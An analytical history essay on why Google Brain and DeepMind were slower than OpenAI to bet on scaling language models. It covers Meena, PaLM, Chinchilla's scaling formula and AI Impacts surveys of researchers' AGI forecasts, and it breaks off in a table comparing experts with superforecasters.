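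In 2012 Quoc Le, Ng, Dean and others published the group's first famous result. They trained a network with about 1 billion connections on 10 million unlabelled stills from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. The network learned only to reconstruct its input from a compressed description, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond to faces. That neuron alone distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

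The researchers then trained the network further on labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. It named the right category 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. Dean remembers this as a 70% improvement in error, but 70% was the relative gain in accuracy, and the error rate fell by about 7%. He also remembers the network having 2 billion parameters and training for several weeks, perhaps because the group described a larger network later that year.

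The group was right about scale but wrong about how to use it. Within months, researchers at the University of Toronto won the main image recognition contest with a much smaller network, trained on two GPUs using labelled images. Google soon hired them, including Sutskever. In 2013 Coates, Ng and colleagues showed that three machines with GPUs could train a network as big as the one that needed 1,000 of Google's computers. Ng built the GPU system at Stanford because, he says, he could move faster there than inside a large company.

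### What Google had before GPT-1

Between early 2016 and June 2017, Google researchers produced three papers that contain much of what a lab would need to build large language models.

The first, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* by Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), was about making language models larger. They trained recurrent networks on nearly a billion words of news, and their best single network had about 1 billion parameters, two-thirds as many as GPT-2 had three years later. It typically gave the correct next word a probability of 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 51 for the previous best. But the training data consisted of separate sentences in random order, so the network could not learn how a paragraph or an argument develops. Rafal Jozefowicz later moved to OpenAI and worked with Radford on the sentiment neuron.

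In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, published in January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues found a way to add parameters without adding much computation. They replaced one layer with thousands of small networks called experts, and a further small network, the gate, chose a few experts for each token. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i} G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

where x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the weight that the gate assigns to it. Almost all the weights are zero, so the computer can skip those experts. The largest version had 131,072 experts with about 1 million parameters each, or 137 billion in total. It did worse than a version half its size, so the method had limits. Still, Shazeer and colleagues wrote that one of their goals was to train a model with a trillion parameters on a trillion words, and that this should be possible with more hardware. The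 sentence is a dated record of ambition for language models in particular, and it is five months older than Sutskever's first email to Musk about large clusters.

The third was the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani, Shazeer and six colleagues published that June in *Attention Is All You Need*. For each position in a text, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys of other positions to decide how relevant they are, and then averages their values according to relevance:

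$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and dₖ is the length of each key. The softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. A computer can do this as a few large matrix multiplications.

Shazeer explained the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks to Ng's newsletter The Batch in *AI Transformed*. A chip that multiplies a single list of numbers by a table of parameters spends 99% of its time fetching the table from memory. To avoid this waste, a recurrent network has to process many texts at once, and storing the intermediate results for all of them limits the size of the network and the length of the texts. A transformer processes every position of a text at once, so it uses each fetched table for many calculations. Shazeer joined the project after hearing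 colleagues in a hallway talk about replacing recurrent networks with attention.

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation. It made scaling more efficient, but they did not present it as a bet on scale. Their larger model had 213 million parameters and took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs, using about as much computation as OpenAI's sentiment neuron model. They said they planned to try the transformer on images, audio and video, but did not predict what a much larger model might do.

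Shazeer kept going, and in November 2018 he and colleagues released Mesh-TensorFlow, software that splits a network's large multiplications across a grid of chips. Each chip computes part of the answer, and the chips then combine the parts. The team used it to train a transformer with 5 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-2, which OpenAI announced three months later. Shazeer (2025) revisited this work in a talk to chip designers and followed the old slides with one that reads "I Told You So", which was a fair claim, at least about model size.

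### Google's lead as Microsoft saw it

Engineers at Microsoft thought Google was far ahead. On 12 June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates about a possible investment in OpenAI. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024) reported it as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI, although most of the released copy, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), is blacked out.

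Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing over whose program could play games most impressively. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Google had published the design of BERT, its 2018 language model, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train the large, 340-million-parameter version. Scott reckoned that by then Google had had a year to put BERT into products and start on bigger models. He wrote that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

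Scott was arguing for an investment, so he had reason to make the gap sound alarming. But he gave details that his colleagues could check and that didn't flatter his own company. His account of BERT shows that much of the difficulty lay outside the published research. Microsoft had plenty of money and a full description of the model, but it still lost half a year. Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted to do the deal, and copied his finance chief.

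Microsoft invested its $1 billion in OpenAI the next month, partly because Scott feared what Google would do next, so Google's lead helped fund GPT-3. Scott expected Google to use its advantage to train larger models. In the public text, he gave no hint that anything inside Google might prevent this.

### Credits for chips

David Luan was vice president of engineering at OpenAI, then led Google's work on large language models and helped run Google Brain. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* (2024), he said that he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed that Shazeer would build a model of that scale first. Google had the computers and the inventors of the transformer, and Shazeer had been talking about a trillion parameters since 2017.

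After joining Google, Luan concluded that Shazeer had never had a chance. Brain gave its researchers credits to spend on chips, at a price set by supply and demand. To run a giant job, Luan said, you "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work". He thinks Google would have destroyed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPUs, the AI chips Google designs.

The colleagues had an incentive to refuse, because a researcher who gave up a year's credits would lose a year of papers, and somebody else would get most of the recognition if the giant model succeeded. Even if they all thought the model was worth training, they might still have kept their credits. Luan adds that research in those years usually meant a few friends writing a paper together, and that Google's managers didn't usually close weaker projects to give a strong one more resources. The research community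 also rewarded novelty. When he and Radford wrote up GPT-2, they expected senior researchers to hate it because the design was an ordinary transformer.

Luan's evidence has some weaknesses. He started his next company in January 2022, so his year of leading the work at Google probably came after GPT-3, and he is inferring that the same obstacle had held Google back earlier. His explanation also credits OpenAI's success to focus, which he had helped to organise there. But Dean, who had more reason to defend Google, said he would "somewhat agree" when Latent Space put Luan's explanation to him. He had written a one-page memo telling colleagues that they were "being stupid" by dividing their computers, best people and best ideas among separate projects. Brain had language models, other groups at Google Research had models that combined text and images, and DeepMind had its own versions of both.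 Two of the DeepMind models he named came out in spring 2022, so the memo probably dates from around then.

Google's use of computation fits this explanation. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by David Patterson, Dean and colleagues at Google, gives computation totals for several of the company's models and for GPT-3.

| Google model | Made public | Built for | Parameters | Training compute, as a share of GPT-3's |
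|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | October 2019 | Many language tasks, after fine-tuning | 11 billion | 13% |
| Meena | January 2020 | Conversation | 2.6 billion | 36% |
| GShard | June 2020 | Translation | about 600 billion, in experts | 4% |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | Research on mixtures of experts | about 1.6 trillion, in experts | 26% |

Shazeer worked on all four networks, which together used about 79% as much computation as GPT-3. Google was using nearly as much computation as OpenAI on large language models, but different teams used it for networks with different designs and purposes.

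### Meena and Shazeer's memo

Meena, which used the most compute of the four, was a chatbot. Daniel De Freitas had joined Google in 2016 hoping to build one, and Shazeer told Business Insider (2023) that De Freitas had few staff. He began the project in the 20% of his time that Google let employees spend on side projects, then recruited others to help in their spare time, including some "who were ignoring their day jobs". The project eventually got 2,048 TPU cores for a month, so the credit system can't have made large jobs impossible.

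*Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) announced Meena in January 2020, when most chatbots worked only if users kept to expected topics. The team asked people to judge whether a chatbot's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the best earlier chatbots scored 56%. Across versions of Meena, this score rose closely with how well the model predicted text. Google had measured one case of a link that OpenAI's scaling-law paper had left open the same month.

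OpenAI's researchers would have used the same amount of computation as Meena to train a much larger network with fewer passes over the text. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, estimate that Meena took more than 14 times as much computation as GPT-2, because its network was 1.7 times as large and it had 8.5 times as much training data. That estimate must be too low, since Meena's team ran the same text through the network more than 100 times.

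Shazeer wrote an internal memo predicting that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to people who described the memo to the Wall Street Journal. Google has never released the text, and the public account is third-hand, through reports such as International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Shazeer was predicting an enormous market for chatbots almost three years before ChatGPT, though no chatbot has yet replaced Google's search engine or earned trillions.

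According to the same account, Google's executives refused to release Meena, citing safety and fairness. When Google announced Meena, it publicly cited concerns about safety and bias for not offering a demonstration. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought Shazeer back.

### Disbelief, caution or allocation

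Shazeer's foresight was at least as good as anyone's at OpenAI. By January 2017 he was aiming for a trillion-parameter language model, while OpenAI's leaders still expected self-play to lead to AGI. But he was making a forecast, whereas betting on scaling requires somebody to take computers away from other people. A lab's failure to bet is therefore weak evidence that nobody there saw the opportunity.

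Ng's founding goal and Dean's motto show that Google Brain's leaders believed in scale. They may not have seen text prediction as the best use of it, which could explain part of what Google did. Larger networks had also improved speech recognition, image recognition and translation, so a manager who believed in scale had no obvious reason to favour text prediction. Even Shazeer described the transformer to The Batch as a better tool for understanding language that would help with translation, search and accessibility, and said that transfer learning had pleasantly surprised him.

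Caution about products explains why the public couldn't use Meena, but it is a poor explanation for why Google didn't train a larger model, because a lab can train a model without releasing it. OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 and still went on to build GPT-3. Google also wasn't slow to use language models when they improved its existing products. In his email, Scott credited models like BERT with a jump of 10 percentage points in a measure of how well Google Search answered questions. A chatbot was different because it might say something offensive under Google's name. If Shazeer was right, it might also replace the search page that brought in most of Google's revenue, though nobody has produced a document in which an executive gives that as a reason for caution.

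In May 2021, a year after GPT-3, Google announced LaMDA, a successor to Meena that had 137 billion parameters in the version it later described. Google was therefore about a year behind in building a comparable model, and the division of its computers is a good explanation for that delay. It didn't offer the public a chatbot until March 2023, almost two years after announcing LaMDA. Since it already had the model, caution must account for most of this second delay.

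Google's system of allocating computing credits explains why a few believers in scaling couldn't assemble the computers themselves. It doesn't fully explain why Google didn't concentrate its investment, because Google's leaders could have overruled the system at any time, and they did combine the projects once they were convinced. The system lasted as long as it did because they weren't yet convinced enough to make 20 researchers stop work.

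OpenAI's position made it easier to concentrate its investment. Luan recalled that he had to find an identity for OpenAI beyond being a smaller Google Brain closer to some employees' homes, and he settled on a few giant bets. A small lab that spread its chips as widely as Google did would have lost to Google in every area. So some of the focus that now looks like foresight was a sensible strategy for a weaker competitor, and OpenAI would have had reason to adopt it even if its leaders had been no surer about language models than Google's were.

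### PaLM and the merger

Google made an OpenAI-style bet with PaLM, a language model it announced in April 2022. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, all of them active for every token. Google trained it on 780 billion tokens with 6,144 TPUs, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight times as much as GPT-3. The team also trained versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. On about a quarter of the tasks in a large collection of tests, going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters improved the score by much more than the gain from 8 billion to 62 billion would have suggested.

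The division that Dean complained about also hurt PaLM. Google had already finished training the model when researchers at DeepMind, its sister company, published evidence that a model of this size needs far more text than PaLM had received. Google announced PaLM a week later.

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Google merged Brain with DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, which Fortune (2026) called a "massive structural shift". The combined lab built the single model that Dean had asked for in his memo. Dean named it Gemini, partly because he thought of the two organisations as twins, and led it with Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Constantin (2026) reported on 5 August, in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, that Dean, Vinyals and Le were leaving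 to found a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, Dean's longtime programming partner.

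## DeepMind: reinforcement learning first, language models later

Demis Hassabis, who took charge of Google's combined AI lab in 2023, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. His co-founders were Shane Legg, a theorist of machine intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked in charities and public policy. They sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 for a reported $650 million. According to a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, he chose Google over Elon Musk mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute. By 2017 DeepMind was spending about $440 million a year, some 15 times what OpenAI spent on its programmes.

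DeepMind therefore had the goal, the money and the computers before OpenAI did. But its founders expected to reach AGI by training agents in games and simulated worlds, and they doubted that learning from text could achieve it.

### Legg's date for AGI

Legg reviewed his predictions each year on his blog. In the review of 7 December 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that human-level AI would most likely arrive around 2025. His expected value was 2028, and he thought there was a 90% chance it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

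Legg started from hardware. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009), a blogger's summary from the same month, reports that he expected computers to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. The first supercomputer in the standard rankings to reach that speed did so in 2022, about two years later than he expected. He also argued around that time that many groups would try brain-like designs, and that those with promising results would get access to the largest machines. OpenAI's history fits this pattern fairly well, except that its design drew little on the brain.

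People now usually quote 2028 as the year by which Legg saw a 50% chance, but in 2009 it was his mean. On 31 December 2011 he described the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mode (most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Such a distribution has a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean above the median, and the three are related by

$$\text{median} = \text{mode}^{1/3} \times \text{mean}^{2/3}$$

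Counting from the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean 16, so the median is 14.9 years away, or about 2027. TIME reports that in a 2011 interview with LessWrong he gave a 50% chance by 2028, a trivial difference of one year.

Legg has kept to that date. He repeated the 50-50 odds to Patel in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. In December 2025 he gave the same odds for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and expected full AGI three to six years later (The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). But if he had kept his 2011 distribution and only ruled out the years that had passed without AGI, he would have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at a little over one in three. So either he had become more optimistic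 or "minimal AGI" is an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2011.

In his 2011 post, Legg also predicted that by the end of 2019 there would be an "impressive proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learnt, that could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's closest early attempt was Gato, announced in May 2022. It was a single transformer that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't process sound. Legg was therefore at least two years too early, a small error for a forecast he made before neural networks had won a major image recognition contest.

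He was much vaguer about design. In 2009 he thought scientists already had a decent outline of how reinforcement learning works in the brain, and that the cortex was the harder part. He guessed that methods such as deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) and temporal graphical models would fill the cortex's role. He was right that researchers would train this component instead of programming it, but his guess gave no hint of transformers or of predicting text. His forecast shows that a person could get the timing of AI progress roughly right from trends in computing power without knowing which methods would work.

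### Why games

Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. His doctoral research showed that the hippocampus, a brain region already known to be crucial to memory, is also needed to imagine new experiences. This encouraged him to think of intelligence as the ability to model a world and act in it, both of which an agent can practise in a game.

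He was sceptical about language from the start. DeepMind's original business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses", as Mallaby notes in a chapter of *The Infinity Machine* (2026) reprinted by UX Magazine. The plan is good evidence because it was written at the time.

Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for the scepticism, one of which he called the grounding problem. A program from the 1990s might store the sentence "a dog has legs" but have no way to connect the word "legs" to the legs in a picture. He used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia, and concluded that they would know a lot but probably wouldn't understand that a dropped glass smashes or what a weight feels like. He thought an agent would have to learn such things by acting, in a robot body or in a simulation.

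His other reason was that the internet held far too little text. He thought capturing the vast range of possible human behaviour might take something like 10⁵⁰ bits of information, and the internet holds roughly 14 trillion words, or about 10¹³.

These arguments were respectable, but they were about what a model could learn from text, which DeepMind could have tested cheaply. Training GPT-2 probably cost less than a thousandth of DeepMind's yearly spending, and DeepMind researchers, including Jack Rae, were working on language models by 2019. The lab had the people and money for a larger test, so Hassabis's theory of intelligence is a likely reason it didn't run one sooner.

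### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar

The games programme produced impressive results, which made the theory look more plausible. In 2013 DeepMind showed a network that had learned to play several Atari games from screen pixels. It then built a series of programs for harder games.

| Program | Trained on | Training hardware that DeepMind reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Human games, then self-play | 50 GPUs for about a month (version of October 2015) | A later version beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 |
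| AlphaZero, December 2017 | Self-play only | 5,000 TPUs to play the games, plus others to train the network | Beat the best programs at chess, shogi and Go |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | Human games, then self-play | 32 TPUs per agent for 44 days (version of October 2019) | Ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players |

AlphaZero improves by repeatedly learning from its own search. Its network looks at a board position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of who will win, v. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, which yields better move probabilities, **π**. After the game, whose result is z, training adjusts the network to reduce

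$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$$

along with a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The left part makes the network better at predicting winners, and the right part makes its first guess about a move more like the result of the search. A better network then makes the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero introduced this method in October 2017, learning Go from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. An estimate that OpenAI published in 2018 implies that training the largest version of AlphaGo Zero took somewhat under 2,000 PF-days, or about half the compute of GPT-3. DeepMind was therefore willing to use compute on a similar scale for one training project two and a half years before OpenAI did, but for reinforcement learning rather than a language model.

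DeepMind's victories in games were weaker evidence for its reinforcement learning approach than they seemed. Go has exact rules, a perfect simulator and an undisputed winner, and few problems outside games have all three. AlphaZero used the same method for three games but trained a separate network for each, so learning Go didn't improve its chess. StarCraft II is closer to ordinary life, because players can't see the whole map and have to act continuously. For that game, DeepMind went back to training first on games played by people. It also used a transformer as part of the network, so its researchers clearly knew about the architecture.

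DeepMind also tried to move beyond games. Around 2017 it built Gaia, a simulated natural landscape in which agents were supposed to learn tasks such as picking apples. Mallaby says in UX Magazine's *Inside the Infinity Machine*, a podcast transcript, that there wasn't yet enough computing power and that the agents got too little reward to learn from. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a successful choice only after the agent has tried it. If, for example, picking an apple took eight correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, an agent choosing at random would succeed once in 10⁸ attempts. It would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding even once in 10 million attempts. An agent that already had a 50% chance of making each choice correctly would succeed once in 256 attempts.

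### Hassabis changes his mind

Hassabis wasn't impressed by GPT-1 or GPT-2. According to Mallaby, Hassabis considered learning from text "a dead end", and the *Book review* quotes the biography's claim that he and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". Hassabis changed his mind in 2020 because GPT-3's answers no longer looked like regurgitation.

Hassabis later told Mallaby that he had come to think language was more grounded than he had assumed, since people who have dropped glasses write about dropping them, and the people who rate a chatbot's answers pass on more of their experience. He also reasoned that if about 14 trillion words are enough to capture most human behaviour, that behaviour must be less varied than he had thought. This second inference is shaky, because a model tested mostly on things people write about may do well without capturing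 what they never write down. But Hassabis was right that "it didn't have to be that way". Training a model on the whole internet could have produced a pathetic result, and he says he would have expected that.

Mallaby interviewed Hassabis after ChatGPT came out, so Hassabis was recalling earlier events. His recollections can be compared with the dates of DeepMind's work on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI described GPT-3, but did not announce it until December 2021. Outsiders who judged by announcements would have thought DeepMind was a year and a half behind, though the real delay was much shorter.

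Some DeepMind researchers stayed with reinforcement learning. In 2021 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues including Richard Sutton published "Reward is Enough", which argued that an agent that learns to maximise reward in a rich enough environment could develop most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence, including language. Hassabis conceded that DeepMind could have done the engineering and scaling "harder and earlier", according to a published summary of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which doesn't identify the interview.

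### Gopher and Chinchilla

Having joined late, DeepMind soon corrected the scaling laws that OpenAI had used to plan GPT-3. Hoffmann, Rae and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a lab with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their methods was to fit the formula

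$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and 1.69 is the floor. The middle term is the loss that comes from having too small a model, and the last term is the loss that comes from having too little text. The table applies the formula to three models, as if all of them had trained on DeepMind's mixture of text.

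| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

Gopher had 60% more parameters than GPT-3, but by this formula the extra parameters barely reduced its loss. More than four-fifths of its loss above the formula's minimum came from training on too little text.

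Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They built one at the top of that range, Chinchilla. The two models took about the same compute to train, 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, by the usual approximation of six FLOP per parameter per training token. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. It also needed less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

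Their rule was that a lab should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a lab would make its model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the model five times larger and using only twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the earlier error to extrapolation from the early stages of training, which made large models with short training runs look better than they were. The survey adds that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than that because small models cost less to run.

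At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text. DeepMind's formula also implies that a model with the right balance of parameters and training text could have matched GPT-3's loss with roughly 40% of the compute. OpenAI's researchers were right that scaling would work, but their own measurements led them to waste more than half of the computation in their most important experiment. GPT-3 still worked because the general idea was right. The researchers misjudged the balance even with the best data anyone had, which suggests that insiders' foresight was not very precise.

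### Mistaken or early

In 2024 reinforcement learning returned to the centre of AI research. OpenAI's o1, released that September, and the reasoning models that followed learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers start with a language model, let it attempt many problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and reward it when a checker finds the answer correct. Mallaby counts these models among the successes of reinforcement learning, which DeepMind had championed. On this view, Hassabis was right about the method but early, because computers were not yet fast enough to make full use of it. Labs are now also returning to simulated worlds, particularly to train robots.

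Critics say that being early in this way is hard to distinguish from being wrong. *Book Review*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Millicosm, blames Google's weak position in 2026 on Hassabis, who kept DeepMind working on a wide range of bets such as weather prediction and theorem proving while other labs concentrated on language models. The essay says those bets haven't succeeded in recent years, but calls looking for whatever might replace today's methods "extremely reasonable". *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google's models were about six months behind the best in coding when Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's CEO in August 2026. But Google was much further behind in early 2023, and Mallaby says that its Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on the leaderboards in late 2025. Google's position three years after the merger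 is therefore weak evidence of whether games were a good bet in 2015.

The way reasoning models learn is better evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it had applied reinforcement learning to a language model that had only been pre-trained to predict text. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The gain came from reinforcement learning, which supports Hassabis. But pre-training had already enabled the model to solve about one problem in six, so it received rewards from the beginning, whereas DeepMind's agents in Gaia could try millions of times without earning one.

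DeepMind had itself used this order for AlphaStar and the first AlphaGo, which learned to imitate human players and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero's success without any human games was more striking and encouraged the belief that an agent could do without human data altogether. Learning without human data works in Go, where even random play ends with a winner. DeepMind was right about reinforcement learning but wrong about the starting point, because for most of what people do, the method became practical only after a model had learned from human writing.

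## What practitioners as a group expected

Sutskever, Amodei and Legg each foresaw part of modern AI, but we can't infer what their profession expected from a few well-known people. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at the main machine learning conferences. Presumably most respondents have trained neural networks, but few have trained the largest ones.

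### Four surveys of researchers

For the first survey, Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences, and the 2023 and 2024 surveys used five conferences and a journal. The questions stayed almost identical from 2016 to 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The sample sizes below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

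| Survey | Respondents | Year by which they gave it a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, although the transformer, GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 all appeared in that time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate survey from late 2019 gave 2060. Among the 2016 respondents who were surveyed again, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that this may have been chance. The big change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most practitioners seem to have revised their expectations in response to a popular product, three years after GPT-3's results were published.

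These dates are less reliable than they look. In December 2024 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the respondents' answer was 2098. That is 56 years after their date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply, a gap much larger than the 12-year shift between surveys. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the answers differ.

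Averaged forecasts also don't show whether a small group of researchers foresaw modern AI. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years. Every respondent might have thought the chance was 10%, or a tenth of them might have been nearly certain while the others ruled it out.

In a mid-2022 survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked language researchers whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing this century. Only 17% agreed, though respondents had guessed that 47% would. A researcher could have rejected a statement this strong and still expected larger models to keep improving. But two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT, such enthusiasm for scaling was a minority view among specialists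 in language processing.

### Milestones in language and reasoning

A forecast about 2061 can't be checked yet, but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them to be reached within ten years. The table compares some of the predicted dates with what happened. Few of these milestones had a formal test, so most of the dates in the third column are rough.

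| Milestone | 50% chance by | Reached | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate most texts as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About 2023 | Small |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex | About 3 years too late |
| Write a history essay that would earn a high-school student a good grade | 2026 | 2022 or 2023, with ChatGPT or GPT-4 | 3 or 4 years too late |
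| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | November 2025, by DeepSeek's account | About 25 years too late |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | Not yet | Unknown |

The respondents did fairly well on language, where their forecasts of eight to ten years were typically off by three. Anyone who relied on those forecasts in 2016 would have expected machines to write competent essays by the mid-2020s. The respondents didn't need to know about transformers or text prediction to give these dates. But they badly misjudged mathematics, where they seem to have assumed that machines would take much longer to do tasks that are hard for people.

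Eight years later, researchers made the same mistake. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), their median forecast in December 2024 was that AI would solve one of the hardest unsolved mathematics problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't validated the solution, and Todd thinks validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

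Respondents predicted practical tasks more accurately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, lists several milestones that respondents thought at least 50% likely by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Coding agents could plausibly do both by 2025 or 2026, so the forecasts were, if anything, slightly too cautious.

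### Why the profession was cautious

Academic researchers had professional reasons to avoid bold forecasts. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, traces their caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. Afterwards, researchers valued rigorous results over predictions. The essay's author recalls a meeting less than ten years earlier where a stranger's first question was when the intelligence explosion would happen. The futurists there argued from very abstract frameworks, and the academics didn't like to speculate at all.

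This would explain how someone could train neural networks every day without forming a view about where the technology was heading. It also means the surveys partly measure a professional habit of not thinking about the long term, since a researcher who has never thought hard about 2040 still has to give an answer.

The samples have biases in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The organizers of the December 2024 survey thought it probably had too few researchers from the leading labs, because those labs now publish less at the conferences it drew on. Only 10% of the 19,874 people they invited replied.

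Academics seem more sceptical than lab researchers that AI will soon speed up its own development explosively. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found this divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. So small a sample can show that a divide exists but gives little idea of its size, and nobody yet knows which side is right.

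### Experts against superforecasters

If practitioners had special foresight, they should predict AI progress better than intelligent people with no background in the field. The Forecasting Research Institute tested roughly this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. The tournament is an imperfect test of practitioners because not all of the AI experts trained models.

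By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
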